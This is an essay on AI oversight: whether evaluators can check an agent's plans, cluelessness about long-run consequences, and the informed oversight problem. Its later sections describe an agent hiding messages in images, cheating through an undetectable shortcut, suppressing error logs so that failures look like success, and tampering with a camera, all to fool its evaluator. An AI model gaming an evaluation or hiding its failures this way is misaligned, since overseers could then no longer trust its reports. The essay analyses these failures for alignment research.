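Christiano doesn't think the halting example matters much for delegating work. If he asked for a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, he would ask for another. He compares the task to building a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and a definition of "tall", so he would ask for a taller pile.

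An evaluator who follows this policy will reject some good plans. In Leike's example, an AI writes code that depends on a certain number being prime, but it has only an intuition that the number is prime and can't supply any evidence. Leike would reject the code, even though the intuition might be correct, and accept slower code instead.

Turing's theorem is also about judging all programs, while an evaluator has to judge only the one they are given. The theorem makes the evaluator's job harder only if an agent can produce some harmful plans more easily than the evaluator can recognize that they are harmful. Wentworth expects that such plans exist, and that an agent trying to get a bad plan approved would look for one that seems obviously fine, so the evaluator would never think to send it back.

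Christiano replies that someone else can then point out the trick. It is very hard to tell that a program has no security holes, but usually easy to confirm a hole that somebody has found. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says this takes an input that triggers the bug and the line where the code stops doing what its author intended. A second AI system could search for flaws, and people would only have to check what it found.

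Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. He had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth answered that he wouldn't expect to notice such examples even if they were common. But Christiano pointed out that anyone who claims a program has a hole can prove it by breaking in. This makes his case strong for software that someone can attack safely. But if the only way to test a plan is to carry it out, demonstrating that it is disastrous would mean causing the disaster.

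Confirming faults one at a time also doesn't show that none are left. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years. Then Percy Heawood found a map on which Kempe's method fails, and others could confirm the flaw. Until then, the lack of any reported flaw was weak evidence that the proof had none.

How much this matters depends on how many missed faults are tolerable. Wentworth says that reviewers find papers easy to review because they don't have to catch every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if a missed error carried the death penalty. Christiano answers that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that for delegating work to AI, a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough. That chance may well make accepting proposals worthwhile on average, but it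 doesn't rule out a catastrophe.

Another reply to Wentworth is that people can check many of the properties that matter, even if not all of them. He answers that a single property they can't check is enough to cause trouble if they can't survive without it. An AI system's honesty toward them might be such a property.

The update at the water plant shows when partial checks help. Suppose, leaving aside the security hole, that there is a 20% chance of a dosing fault, which is equally likely to be in any of ten parts of the code. If the engineers check nine parts thoroughly and find nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 2.4%, and the net value rises from −285 million litres to about +242 million.

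Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the supplier wants to plant a fault, and that it knows which part the engineers can't check. Any fault will be in that part, so the nine clean results don't change the probability of a fault, and the net value is still −285 million litres. Sending the update back doesn't help, because a malicious supplier will put the fault in the same place next time.

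### Two claims about a chess position

Chess has a fixed standard and no hidden facts, but some claims about a position are far easier to check than others. Suppose each side has 30 legal moves at every turn. An agent claims that White can force checkmate in two moves, and names White's first move and a mating answer to each of Black's 30 replies. The evaluator plays through the 30 lines and confirms that each ends in mate. Someone looking for the mate without help might have to examine 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines. The evaluator doesn't need to trust the agent or be good at chess, because a false claim will fail in at least one of the 30 lines.

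Now suppose the agent claims to have found the best move in the middle of the game, with 40 moves left for each side. The game could continue in about 10^118 ways. Even a list with one reply to everything Black might do would contain about 10^59 lines. To show that the move is best, the agent would also have to compare it with 29 others. The evaluator can quickly reject a move that loses the queen for nothing, but failing to find a refutation doesn't confirm the agent's claim.

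Leike says in his talk that chess is easy to evaluate because one can just look at who won. This works well for judging players, who can easily play thousands of games. It is less reliable for judging a single move, since a player can make a bad move and still win if the opponent then makes a worse one.

A member of his audience brought up a 1990 theorem, which implies that if White has a forced win, an agent with unlimited computing power could convince an evaluator of this by answering randomly chosen questions. The evaluator would need only modest computing power, and would learn that White can win, but not how. But the agent would first have to solve the game, which nobody can do. The method also requires translating the rules exactly into algebra, and nobody has a precise enough description of a city's water supply to do that.

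### What makes a plan checkable

People who disagree about whether checking a plan is easier than finding one often have different tasks in mind. The answer depends largely on whether a correct claim has a short proof, whether there is a fixed standard to check it against, and how soon anyone who acts on it learns the result.

| Claim | Short proof | Fixed standard | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| White mates in two | An answer to each reply | Yes | Two moves later |
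| This is White's best move | None known | Yes | The end of the game, after many other moves |
| The update has a dosing fault | An input that triggers it | Yes | Minutes, on a spare controller |
| The update has a positive net value | None known | Yes, by assumption | Up to a year, mixed with other causes |
| The diet is healthy | None known | Roughly | Years |

A check is also less reliable when someone has selected the proposal to pass it, but this matters less if there is a complete proof. Leike imagines an AI system that proves theorems. People could use its proofs without trusting the system, because a simple program can check every step. Quick feedback offers less protection than a proof, because an update can work throughout a one-month test and then fail in the summer, when demand is highest.

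Checking is harder for researchers who have no fixed standard. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reports little progress on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", even though his team spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising them. He says alignment research as a whole is such a task, but some areas have usable measures of success. He is more optimistic than in 2022, partly because people can still read and understand what AI systems produce. He expects that many current methods will no longer work in the same way once people can't.

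An evaluator with a known utility function has the fixed standard that Leike's team lacks, but that standard applies to outcomes, and the evaluator has only a proposal. A critic can prove that the update at the water plant is faulty by producing one input that makes it overdose the water. One example can't prove that the update does more good than harm, because that depends on everything that might happen during the year.

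## Do distant and unpredictable effects put net value out of reach?

The water plant's utility function covers litres and dollars for only one year, but most people also care about what happens after that. Someone who wants people's lives to go well has no obvious reason to ignore those who will live in 200 years, and even a small change to a city's pumps will affect them in ways that nobody can trace. Philosophers have worried for more than a century that such effects make it impossible to judge any action by its consequences. They use the term cluelessness for having no adequate grounds to say which of two actions has the better total consequences.

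### Lenman's argument

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used cluelessness to attack consequentialism, in the form that says the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) break his argument into nine steps. In a shorter form, it goes as follows:

1. An act that changes who is born has massive consequences, and nobody can work out what most of them are.
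2. Many of the most important acts change who is born. A very large number of trivial acts also do so indirectly.
3. The consequences of these acts that people can foresee are therefore a drop in the ocean.
4. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, people usually can't tell whether an important act is right.
5. When Hitler started the Holocaust, he changed who was born on a vast scale. So consequentialism implies that people can't tell whether he acted wrongly.
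6. People can tell that he did, so consequentialism is false.

If the first three steps are right, an evaluator who needs to know an action's net value has a problem whichever moral theory is correct. This is because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, as Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016).

Greaves shows how a trivial act can change who is born. A man helps an old lady across the road, so both of them get home slightly later. They delay other people by a few seconds, and those people delay others. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and the delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. The child then does things that the other possible child would not have done, and many of these matter more than the old lady's safe crossing.

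*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells a story from a priest in the German city of Passau, who reported that his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, had as a boy saved another boy from drowning in the Danube. Kühberger said the boy he saved was Adolf Hitler.

### Do the effects fade or cancel out?

G. E. Moore thought in 1903 that no judgement of right and wrong could be even probable unless an act's distant effects usually leave the verdict unchanged. He suggested that they do, because an act makes a large difference to a small area at first and only trifling differences to a wide area later. In 1973 J. J. C. Smart compared these later effects to the furthest ripples on a pond. If Moore and Smart were right, an evaluator could ignore an act's effects beyond the first few years.

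Greaves replies that changes in who is born don't fade like ripples, because each generation contains more people who owe their existence to the original act. Different people would still live, with different joys and sorrows, even if individuals matter less to history than this suggests. For example, the MIT notes mention the possibility that the Holocaust would have happened even if Hitler had never been born.

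Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to answer another suggestion, that the good and bad effects cancel each other out. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent far effects, each worth +1 or −1 at even odds. Their total is equally likely to be positive or negative, but on average it lies about 80 away from zero. With a million effects, the average distance is about 800. If the act also has a near effect worth +10, the overall result is positive about 54% of the time with 10,000 far effects and just over 50% with a million.

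An evaluator can also give later events less weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life in 1,000 years counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today. Mogensen sets this option aside, citing the philosopher John Broome's remark that most philosophers oppose it. But an evaluator with a known utility function doesn't have to decide whether to discount, since the function already specifies how much later outcomes count. If it counts only outcomes within a year, as at the water plant, events in the 22nd century can't change the verdict. The rest of the argument concerns functions that also count outcomes in the distant future.

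### Actual and expected consequences

The standard reply to Lenman accepts that far effects are huge and unpredictable, but denies that this matters for a decision. Suppose an act has a near effect worth +10 and a far effect worth either plus or minus one million, at even odds. Its expected value is

10 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 10

The act's expected net value is the same as it would be without the distant effect. The act turns out well only half the time, but the evaluator has a reason to accept it and no reason to refuse.

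Greaves defends the even odds by pairing stories. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The far effects therefore contribute nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. The evaluator needs only this difference, so it doesn't matter that nobody can estimate the total expected value of either act.

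Lenman replies that people presumably follow expected value because it leads to better results, but they can't tell whether it does. In the example, an evaluator would have to accept about ten billion independent acts of this kind before the near effects added up to as much as the typical swing in the far ones. This weakens the case for expected value as a way of getting good results overall. But the near effect is still worth having, however large the far effects are. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

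Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that comparing the actual consequences of alternative actions makes no sense, even for someone who knows everything. If a woman helps an old lady instead of going to the pub, that trip has no consequences, because it never happened. One can ask only what would have happened if she had gone. Suppose somebody would have tossed a coin after she arrived. The coin might have landed heads and might have landed tails, so Hájek thinks it is false both that it would have landed heads and that it would have landed tails. He says the same about which children people would have conceived, and about all their descendants.

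The problem remains even if the laws of nature are deterministic, because "she goes to the pub" doesn't specify the millisecond at which she walks in. Even if God told her that arriving one millisecond earlier would lead to a wonderful future, she couldn't control her steps that precisely. Hájek calls this clumsiness. Some philosophers disagree with him and hold that there is always a fact about what would have happened, even if nobody can know it.

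Hájek considers three rescues. Two replace claims about what would happen with probabilities, and the third counts only short-term consequences, described in general terms. Probabilities handle one of his examples well. A psychopath connects a doomsday device to a fair coin. Billions of people might die as a result, and a 50% chance of that is enough to make the act terrible, even though it isn't true that they would die. An evaluator who judges by net value already uses probabilities, so Hájek's objection to comparing actual consequences doesn't apply, though the evaluator still has to get those probabilities from somewhere.

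### Simple and complex cluelessness

The even odds rely on a principle of indifference, under which people with no more evidence for one possibility than for another should consider them equally likely. Lenman, like many philosophers, rejects this principle because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. The chance that the book is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one quarter if they are red, blue, green and yellow.

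Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks some restricted version must be true. People use one when they assign a 50% chance of heads to a coin they know nothing about, and researchers use one when they analyse medical trials. Nobody has formulated the right restrictions. Still, the two stories about the dictator are exact counterparts, and it would be strange to give one of them a probability of 90%.

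She calls such cases simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that the far effects of one act would tend to be much better than those of another and reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Those who rank it highly mainly count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But a child who survives adds a person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may have children too, though parents may have fewer children when fewer of them die. Mogensen reports that studies disagree about how far this offsets the lives saved. It is also unclear whether a larger population is good, since more people strain the environment but also produce more inventions. And if foreigners pay for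 the nets, governments may come under less pressure to provide healthcare themselves.

These arguments don't come in mirror-image pairs. The case that the world has too many people rests on different evidence from the case that it has too few, so being unsure which is stronger doesn't make the odds exactly even. Suppose the evaluator can say only that the probability *q* of the good far effect lies between 0.49 and 0.51. The expected value is

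10 + 1,000,000 × (2q − 1)

which is −19,990 at one end of the range and +20,010 at the other. It changes sign at *q* = 0.499995. Narrowing the range tenfold, to between 0.499 and 0.501, still leaves an expected value anywhere from −1,990 to +2,010. Running more simulations doesn't help either, because the evaluator doesn't know which probability to put into them.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

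### Choosing with a range of probabilities

On the orthodox view, a rational person in this position settles on one probability. Someone who settles on 0.5001 will value the act at +210 and accept it, while someone who settles on 0.4999 will value it at −190 and refuse. The two may have the same evidence and utility function, and on this view neither has made a mistake.

The alternative is to keep the whole range, which philosophers call having imprecise probabilities. Maximising expected value then no longer settles the choice, because the act has no single expected value. Greaves and Mogensen discuss several rules that could replace it. The table applies them to the act worth between −19,990 and +20,010, assuming that refusing is worth exactly zero.

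| Rule | When an option is permissible | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No single alternative is better under every probability in the range | Accept or refuse |
| Liberal rule | The option is best under at least one probability | Accept or refuse |
| Restrictive rule | No alternative is better under any probability | Both are forbidden |
| Supervaluational rule | The option is best under every probability; if under only some, it is indeterminate | Indeterminate |
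| Gamma-maximin | Its lowest expected value is at least as high as that of any alternative | Refuse |

Mogensen doesn't claim that maximality is correct, but he knows of no rule that is better overall. A pair of bets described by the philosopher Adam Elga shows its best-known fault. Suppose the chance of rain lies somewhere between 10% and 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the other pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. But each bet has a negative expected value under some probability in the range, so maximality allows someone to refuse first one and then the other.

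The liberal rule has the same fault. It also forbids a common pattern of choices about an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black supports both preferences. Gamma-maximin allows both preferences and avoids Elga's problem, but it requires people to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct, and may even require them to pay to avoid free information.

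Incomparable options differ from tied ones, because a small bonus would decide between two options that were exactly equal. But adding 1,000 to the act in the table leaves it worth between −18,990 and +21,010, so it still isn't clearly better than refusing. Greaves thinks the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable is the supervaluational rule, under which the person has to do something definite while nothing settles whether it is permissible.

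### Bednets and wishes

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice that looks easy, between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children. In 2013, for example, a boy who had been treated for leukaemia spent a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. An average wish costs about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could achieve something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. So if only the near effects count, the price of one wish could buy between two and ten such outcomes.

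But Mogensen argues that near effects account for very little of the difference in expected value. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a reduction of one in ten thousand trillion is worth at least one life. Bednets may affect the environment and the pace of invention, and so may change the risk by at least that much in either direction. Mogensen thinks the evidence is too ambiguous to rule out all the probability estimates that favour Make-A-Wish. If so, under maximality, a donor who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the bednets.

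The liberal rule might still exclude Make-A-Wish if donors had more charities to choose from. For example, if bednets are harmful because they increase the population, paying for family planning might do more good than granting a wish. Mogensen doubts that anyone has shown that such alternatives have no harmful side effects of their own. He is also sceptical about projects aimed directly at the long-term future, because nobody can observe whether they work.

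He admits that he can't prove the range of reasonable probabilities is wide enough for his argument, and he relies on intuition here. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones, so the verdict can depend on an arbitrary choice of where to draw it. In the earlier example, if the range starts at 0.499996, the act is worth at least +2 and maximality requires the evaluator to accept it. If the range starts at 0.499994, the act might be worth −2 and the evaluator may refuse it. This is a good reason not to treat maximality's verdict as precise, but moving the edge slightly doesn't change the verdict when the act's range of possible values extends far below zero.

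### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Assigning even a range of probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) that people have no such list for the total consequences of an act. Nobody has thought of some of the outcomes, and people can describe others too roughly to judge how good they are. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness.

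Suppose the outcomes an evaluator has thought of have a combined probability of 99% and an average value of +10. The evaluator knows only that the outcomes making up the remaining 1% have an average value between −10,000 and +10,000. The act's expected value is then between about −90 and +110.

DiGiovanni's summary of the argument, also called *Cluelessness* (2026), has three premises. The first is that preferring one act to another on impartial grounds requires an argument that the preferred act's total consequences are better in expectation. The second is that nobody has such an argument if their understanding of the consequences is coarse enough. The third is that everybody's understanding is that coarse. He concludes that no act is preferable to any other on these grounds.

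DiGiovanni rejects the objection that unknown outcomes are as likely to be good as bad and so should cancel out, as in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether outcomes are good or bad doesn't make the two equally likely, and that discovering a new consideration should also change what people expect of those they haven't discovered. Greaves and William MacAskill object that unawareness is no more fundamental a challenge to expected value than ordinary uncertainty, since people can still make trade-offs when information is missing. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify what they are trading off.

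Another objection is that people also overlook things in everyday decisions, yet aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni agrees, but says people can trust their judgement when they understand how something works and have often succeeded in similar cases, and that they have neither advantage when judging consequences for the whole future. He points out that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, keep discovering considerations that make an apparently good project look bad.

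*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* replies that this shows only that the question is hard. People are clueless in DiGiovanni's sense only if they could not form any reasonable judgement however carefully they investigated, and it is too early to conclude that. This is a persuasive reason not to treat cluelessness as permanent, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to decide before the investigation ends.

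### Acting anyway

Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false. Greaves concludes that people can act on foreseeable effects in simple cases, but she doesn't settle the complex ones. She notes that choosing a career, having children and raising taxes have the same structure as the complex cases, and that someone paralysed by every such choice would seem unwell. So either people worry too much about cluelessness when they give to charity, or she hasn't yet found what distinguishes giving from these other choices. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the bednets are the better choice, but he can't find a decision theory that supports this choice, gives the long term its full weight and accounts properly for the uncertainty.

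DiGiovanni doesn't recommend doing nothing. People can still be honest and compassionate, because their reasons for this don't depend on the total consequences. He also advises people who reject his argument. If they think they can legitimately set aside the effects they are clueless about, they should probably favour projects with near-term benefits. If they think they should form a best guess about everything, they should look for projects that still seem good after accounting for even very speculative effects. A commenter on the 2026 post argued that people should carry on as before, because they still know what to do if they aren't clueless, and have nothing to guide them if they are.

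Refusing an action doesn't avoid the problem, since the baseline has distant effects too. An evaluator who refuses whenever the far future is unclear would also have to refuse to leave things as they are. For most decisions about water pumps, as with helping the old lady, the distant effects are probably as likely to be good as bad, so the evaluator can judge by the litres of water. But this assumes that the agent knows no more about the far future than the evaluator does. If the agent proposed the action because it foresaw a distant effect, good and bad effects are no longer equally likely.

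## What goes wrong when the agent knows something the evaluator does not?

The engineers who wrote the update for the water plant spent months on it, so they know things that the evaluator doesn't. Whether the city should install the update may depend on one of these facts. The evaluator could be a better engineer than any of them, with faster computers and a wider knowledge of water plants, and still lack that fact.

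In 2016 Christiano named this the informed oversight problem. An agent A produces an output *y*, an evaluator B scores it, and training changes A so that its outputs score higher. B is smarter and better informed overall than A, and wants to score *y* by its true utility. To do this, B has to take into account everything A knows about *y*, including whatever A learned while producing it.

Jessica Taylor, who wrote Arbital's article on the problem, says the score should be an efficient estimate of the utility relative to A, meaning that nothing A knows should let it predict whether the score is too high or too low. If B's scores have this property, A maximizes its expected score by trying to produce the output with the highest utility.

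Scores that are right on average can lack this property. Suppose that 5% of updates have a dosing fault that the evaluator can't detect. The evaluator values every update at 165 million litres, which is the correct average. But a supplier who knows that an update has the fault knows that its true value is −2,685 million litres. If faulty updates are cheaper to write, the supplier can write more of them and still get the same score. Once more than 10.5% of updates are faulty, the city loses on average by accepting updates.

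### Plagiarism

Christiano used plagiarism to illustrate the problem. Taylor and colleagues describe a version in which an AI system learns to write original novels by studying human ones. Even a system much less intelligent than the person who scores its work can copy a novel and change the wording by some simple rule, so that a text search doesn't find the original. Anyone who compared the two books would see the copying, but the evaluator doesn't know which book to compare with the new one.

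The evaluator knows what originality is and can recognise a copy, so it lacks only the title of the copied book. Suppose there are ten million novels, and a computer needs one second to compare the manuscript with each. Checking them all would take about 116 days, while the agent only had to open one book. But an evaluator with 10,000 computers could finish in about 17 minutes, so enough resources would solve this problem.

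### An oracle with a shortcut

Christiano also gave a toy model in which extra resources don't help. It uses an oracle O, a function that turns any string of bits into a random-looking string. Anyone can query it, but nobody can see how it works. B gives A a string *x* of 20 bits and asks for a string *y* that passes a certain test for that *x*. An honest agent has to try strings one at a time. About one in 2^20 passes, so the search takes about a million queries.

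A can also cheat by choosing any string *z* of 160 bits, writing two copies of *x* after it, and sending the result to the oracle. The reply, O(*zxx*), passes B's test after only one query. This reply is worthless under the utility function, much like a copied novel. B knows the function exactly, but can't apply it without knowing whether *y* came from the shortcut.

To expose the cheat, B needs *z*. A knows *z* because A chose it, but B would have to search through 2^160 strings. At a billion billion strings a second, this would take about 5 × 10^22 years. Being ten times or even a million times as fast as A would not help B in practice.

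Passing the test can even be evidence against an answer. Suppose that half of all agents are honest and can make 1,000 queries each, and half cheat. About one honest agent in 1,000 finds a passing string, while every cheat has one, so about 99.9% of passing answers are worthless. Training on these scores would push agents towards cheating, because it earns a high score about 1,000 times as often.

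The problem disappears if B can see A's queries. If A cheated, the record contains the query *zxx*, which B can repeat to get *y*. If the record contains only failed attempts followed by a success, B knows that A did the work honestly. This works only if the record is complete and B can read it.

An agent's reasoning may not be as easy to read as queries to an oracle. Taylor considers letting B see A's thought processes, but objects that B would then have to understand something about how A's mind works. She would prefer a method that needs only weak assumptions about how A thinks. Similarly, a supplier could give the city every note its engineers made, and the city might still be unable to find the one that matters.

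### Short proofs of goodness and badness

Taylor adds a pair of tasks that use a one-way function, again called O, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, which is widely used in computer security, is an example.

Suppose the utility function rewards A for producing a string that equals O(111*x*) for some *x*, meaning O applied to an input that begins with 111. B can't tell from the string alone whether A did this. But A can prove it by giving B *x*, which B can check with one computation.

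Now suppose the utility function rewards strings that do not equal O(111*x*) for any short *x*. A is supposed to pick a string at random. If A cheats by computing O(111*x*) for some short *x*, that *x* proves the output is bad. An honest A has no such proof that its output is good, because it would have to rule out every short *x*.

There can also be a short proof that a partial sudoku solution is correct. Suppose a puzzle has many solutions, and A fills in a few cells from one of them. B may be better at sudoku and still not know whether these cells belong to any solution, since B's own solutions will mostly be different. A can prove that they do by showing the rest of its grid.

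In a comment on the Arbital article, Christiano points out that an evaluator can easily get agents to justify their answers when good answers have short proofs that they are good, because it can assume the worst if a proof is missing. But when the only short proofs are those showing that a bad answer is bad, an honest agent has no proof to give and a dishonest one doesn't want to give one. The evaluator receives no proof in either case, so it can't use the missing proof to tell the two agents apart.

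Christiano expects realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides. At the water plant, a dosing fault has a short proof, but safety has no known one. Suppose that there is a 20% chance of a fault, leaving aside the security hole, and that the supplier would have found it. What the evaluator should conclude from the supplier's silence depends on how often suppliers report the faults they find:

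| Share of known faults that suppliers report | Chance of a fault after silence | Net value in millions of litres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | −285 |
| Half | 11% | −18 |
| 60% | 9% | +42 |
| All | 0% | +315 |

The evaluator can't tell how candid the supplier is by studying the update. Researchers have proposed disclosure rules, penalties and debates between AI systems to bring out the negative arguments.

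### Hidden messages

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks harmless. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI system that draws pictures of cats and a second system, the evaluator, that must check them for secret messages. A digital picture consists of numbers, and changing the last binary digit of each makes no visible difference. In a picture with no hidden message, these digits are random. An encrypted message also looks random to anyone without the key, so the evaluator can't tell whether a picture contains one, even if it is more intelligent than the system that draws them.

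The evaluator therefore has to give both kinds of picture the same score. A high score rewards pictures with messages, and a low score fails to reward pictures without them. Taylor mentions that the evaluator could make the agent choose the digits in a provably random way, but she doubts that this would work for very different problems. An evaluator can't, for example, have the supplier choose every line of a pump controller at random.

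Christiano found the example somewhat unsatisfying because hiding a message takes more work than producing random digits, and an agent with nobody to write to has no reason to do it. Plagiarism is more realistic in that it saves the agent work, but it puts the evaluator at much less of a disadvantage. He asked for a plausible example in which cheating is easier than honest work and also extremely hard to detect. If there is none, he thought it would be very interesting to understand why.

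Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested a candidate in which the agent receives a network and has to return a different one that shares a certain property with it. The agent can cheat by returning the same network in disguise. She wasn't sure that the example worked, partly because there may be a fast way to recognise the disguise. Whether it works matters because an evaluator with ample resources can run the necessary checks if every tempting shortcut is only moderately hard to detect, as with plagiarism.

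### Utility functions that nobody can apply

In 2016, Christiano criticised Kosoy's plan for inferring human values. He worried that it would produce a utility function that, like the one in his oracle model, is simple to state but practically impossible to apply to a given output.

Kosoy first suggested solving the problem by training a detector on examples, since anyone can produce cheats of the form O(*zxx*) and label them worthless. Christiano replied that this might yield the best possible detector, but not necessarily an accurate one. If no efficient method can distinguish cheats from honest answers, the best detector will do little more than estimate how common cheats are. An agent trained on its scores would learn nothing about avoiding cheats.

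Kosoy agreed and proposed a stricter condition. It should be possible to generate a situation together with a program that scores any output in that situation. For example, a teacher can make a sudoku by filling in a grid and erasing some digits. She can mark any answer immediately, however hard the puzzle is, because she has kept the full grid. Similarly, a programmer who puts a broken valve into a simulated water plant knows where it is, and can use that knowledge to score an update.

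Kosoy suggested considering only utility functions that meet this condition, since she doubted it was meaningful to speak of agents with arbitrary ones. Her system would train on invented worlds whose inhabitants had known preferences, and people would then apply it to the real world. In the oracle model, by contrast, knowing how *x* came about doesn't help anyone score *y*.

Christiano doubted that anyone could build suitable training worlds, because they would have to be as complex as the real one. Kosoy answered that they need only be as complex as the AI system's picture of people and their surroundings. Christiano replied that the system could still tell such a world from the real one. It can see that humans solve sudokus, for example, even if it can't solve them the way humans do, so the simulated people would need most human abilities. He strongly suspected that researchers would build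 powerful AI before they could simulate anything even vaguely human-like.

Language models can now imitate human conversation, which makes one part of this objection less convincing than it was in 2016. But an imitation of a person doesn't come with a program that calculates how good any given action would be for that person. And like someone solving a newspaper sudoku, an evaluator at a real water plant doesn't start with the answers, because the plant wasn't built from a known solution.

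### Seeing only part of what happened

Evaluators often don't see everything an agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who know exactly how good each outcome is but see only some of the evidence about which outcome occurred. The paper applies this analysis to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI systems. People say which of two attempts at a task they prefer, and training makes the system behave more like the preferred attempts.

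In their model, an attempt is a sequence of states of the world. Each state has a reward, and the rewards add up to the attempt's true value, G. The evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file, and forms beliefs about which sequences could have produced them. The evaluator then judges the attempt by its expected value under those beliefs:

G_obs = the average of G over the sequences that fit the log, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks they are

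The evaluator usually prefers the attempt with the higher G_obs, especially when the difference is large. The training method assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that, if each state always produces the same observation, training therefore favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, regardless of its average G.

An attempt's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, again with a minimum of zero. The definitions of two kinds of failure compare the trained behaviour with the behaviour that is truly best:

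- Deceptive inflation means that the average overestimation error is larger and the behaviour looks better to the evaluator.
- Overjustification means that the average underestimation error is smaller but the behaviour is truly worse.

Whenever this kind of training produces behaviour that isn't truly best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best to the evaluator, at least one of these failures occurs.

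For example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. Stopping after the driver is worth 1, installing both is worth 11, and failing to install CUDA is worth −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages. If it does, a failure is worth −5 because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures, but the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the driver.

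Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure, so it values the attempt at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
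| Tries to install CUDA and suppresses any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training will teach the assistant to suppress errors, which is deceptive inflation. When an installation fails, the evaluator then sees a log they value at −2 instead of one that shows a loss of 4. Logging the errors would look better only if the evaluator thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 5/6.

But a suspicious evaluator can cause the other failure. Suppose that CUDA installs only 10% of the time and that, when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator is 90% sure that the assistant tried to install it, failed and hid the failure. The assistant ought to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but the evaluator would value this at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and logging any error is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. The evaluator rates this option highest, so the assistant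 learns to attempt installations that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting accounting for last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

An evaluator who knew the assistant's habits would not make these mistakes. If the assistant always tries to install CUDA and always suppresses errors, a log with no mention of CUDA means the installation failed. The evaluator would therefore value that log at −5 and correctly value the behaviour at 3 on average. Lang and colleagues show that any ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the agent behaves will value its behaviour correctly on average, but they consider this assumption unrealistic.

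They also tried telling the training method what the evaluator believed and could see. With simulated evaluators, this led to the best behaviour in three of four tests, one of them by luck. In the remaining test, which had the same numbers as the table, the assistant still learned to suppress errors. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the suppression, so the evaluator's choices can't show which one the evaluator would prefer.

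### The diamond in the vault

An evaluator who can't see what happened could ask the agent. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why the answers may be unreliable. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video they judged to be good.

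Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, and another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. In both cases the predicted video looks fine. But to predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge and want to train AI systems to report it.

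The obvious method is to add a component, called the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor represents and puts it into human terms.
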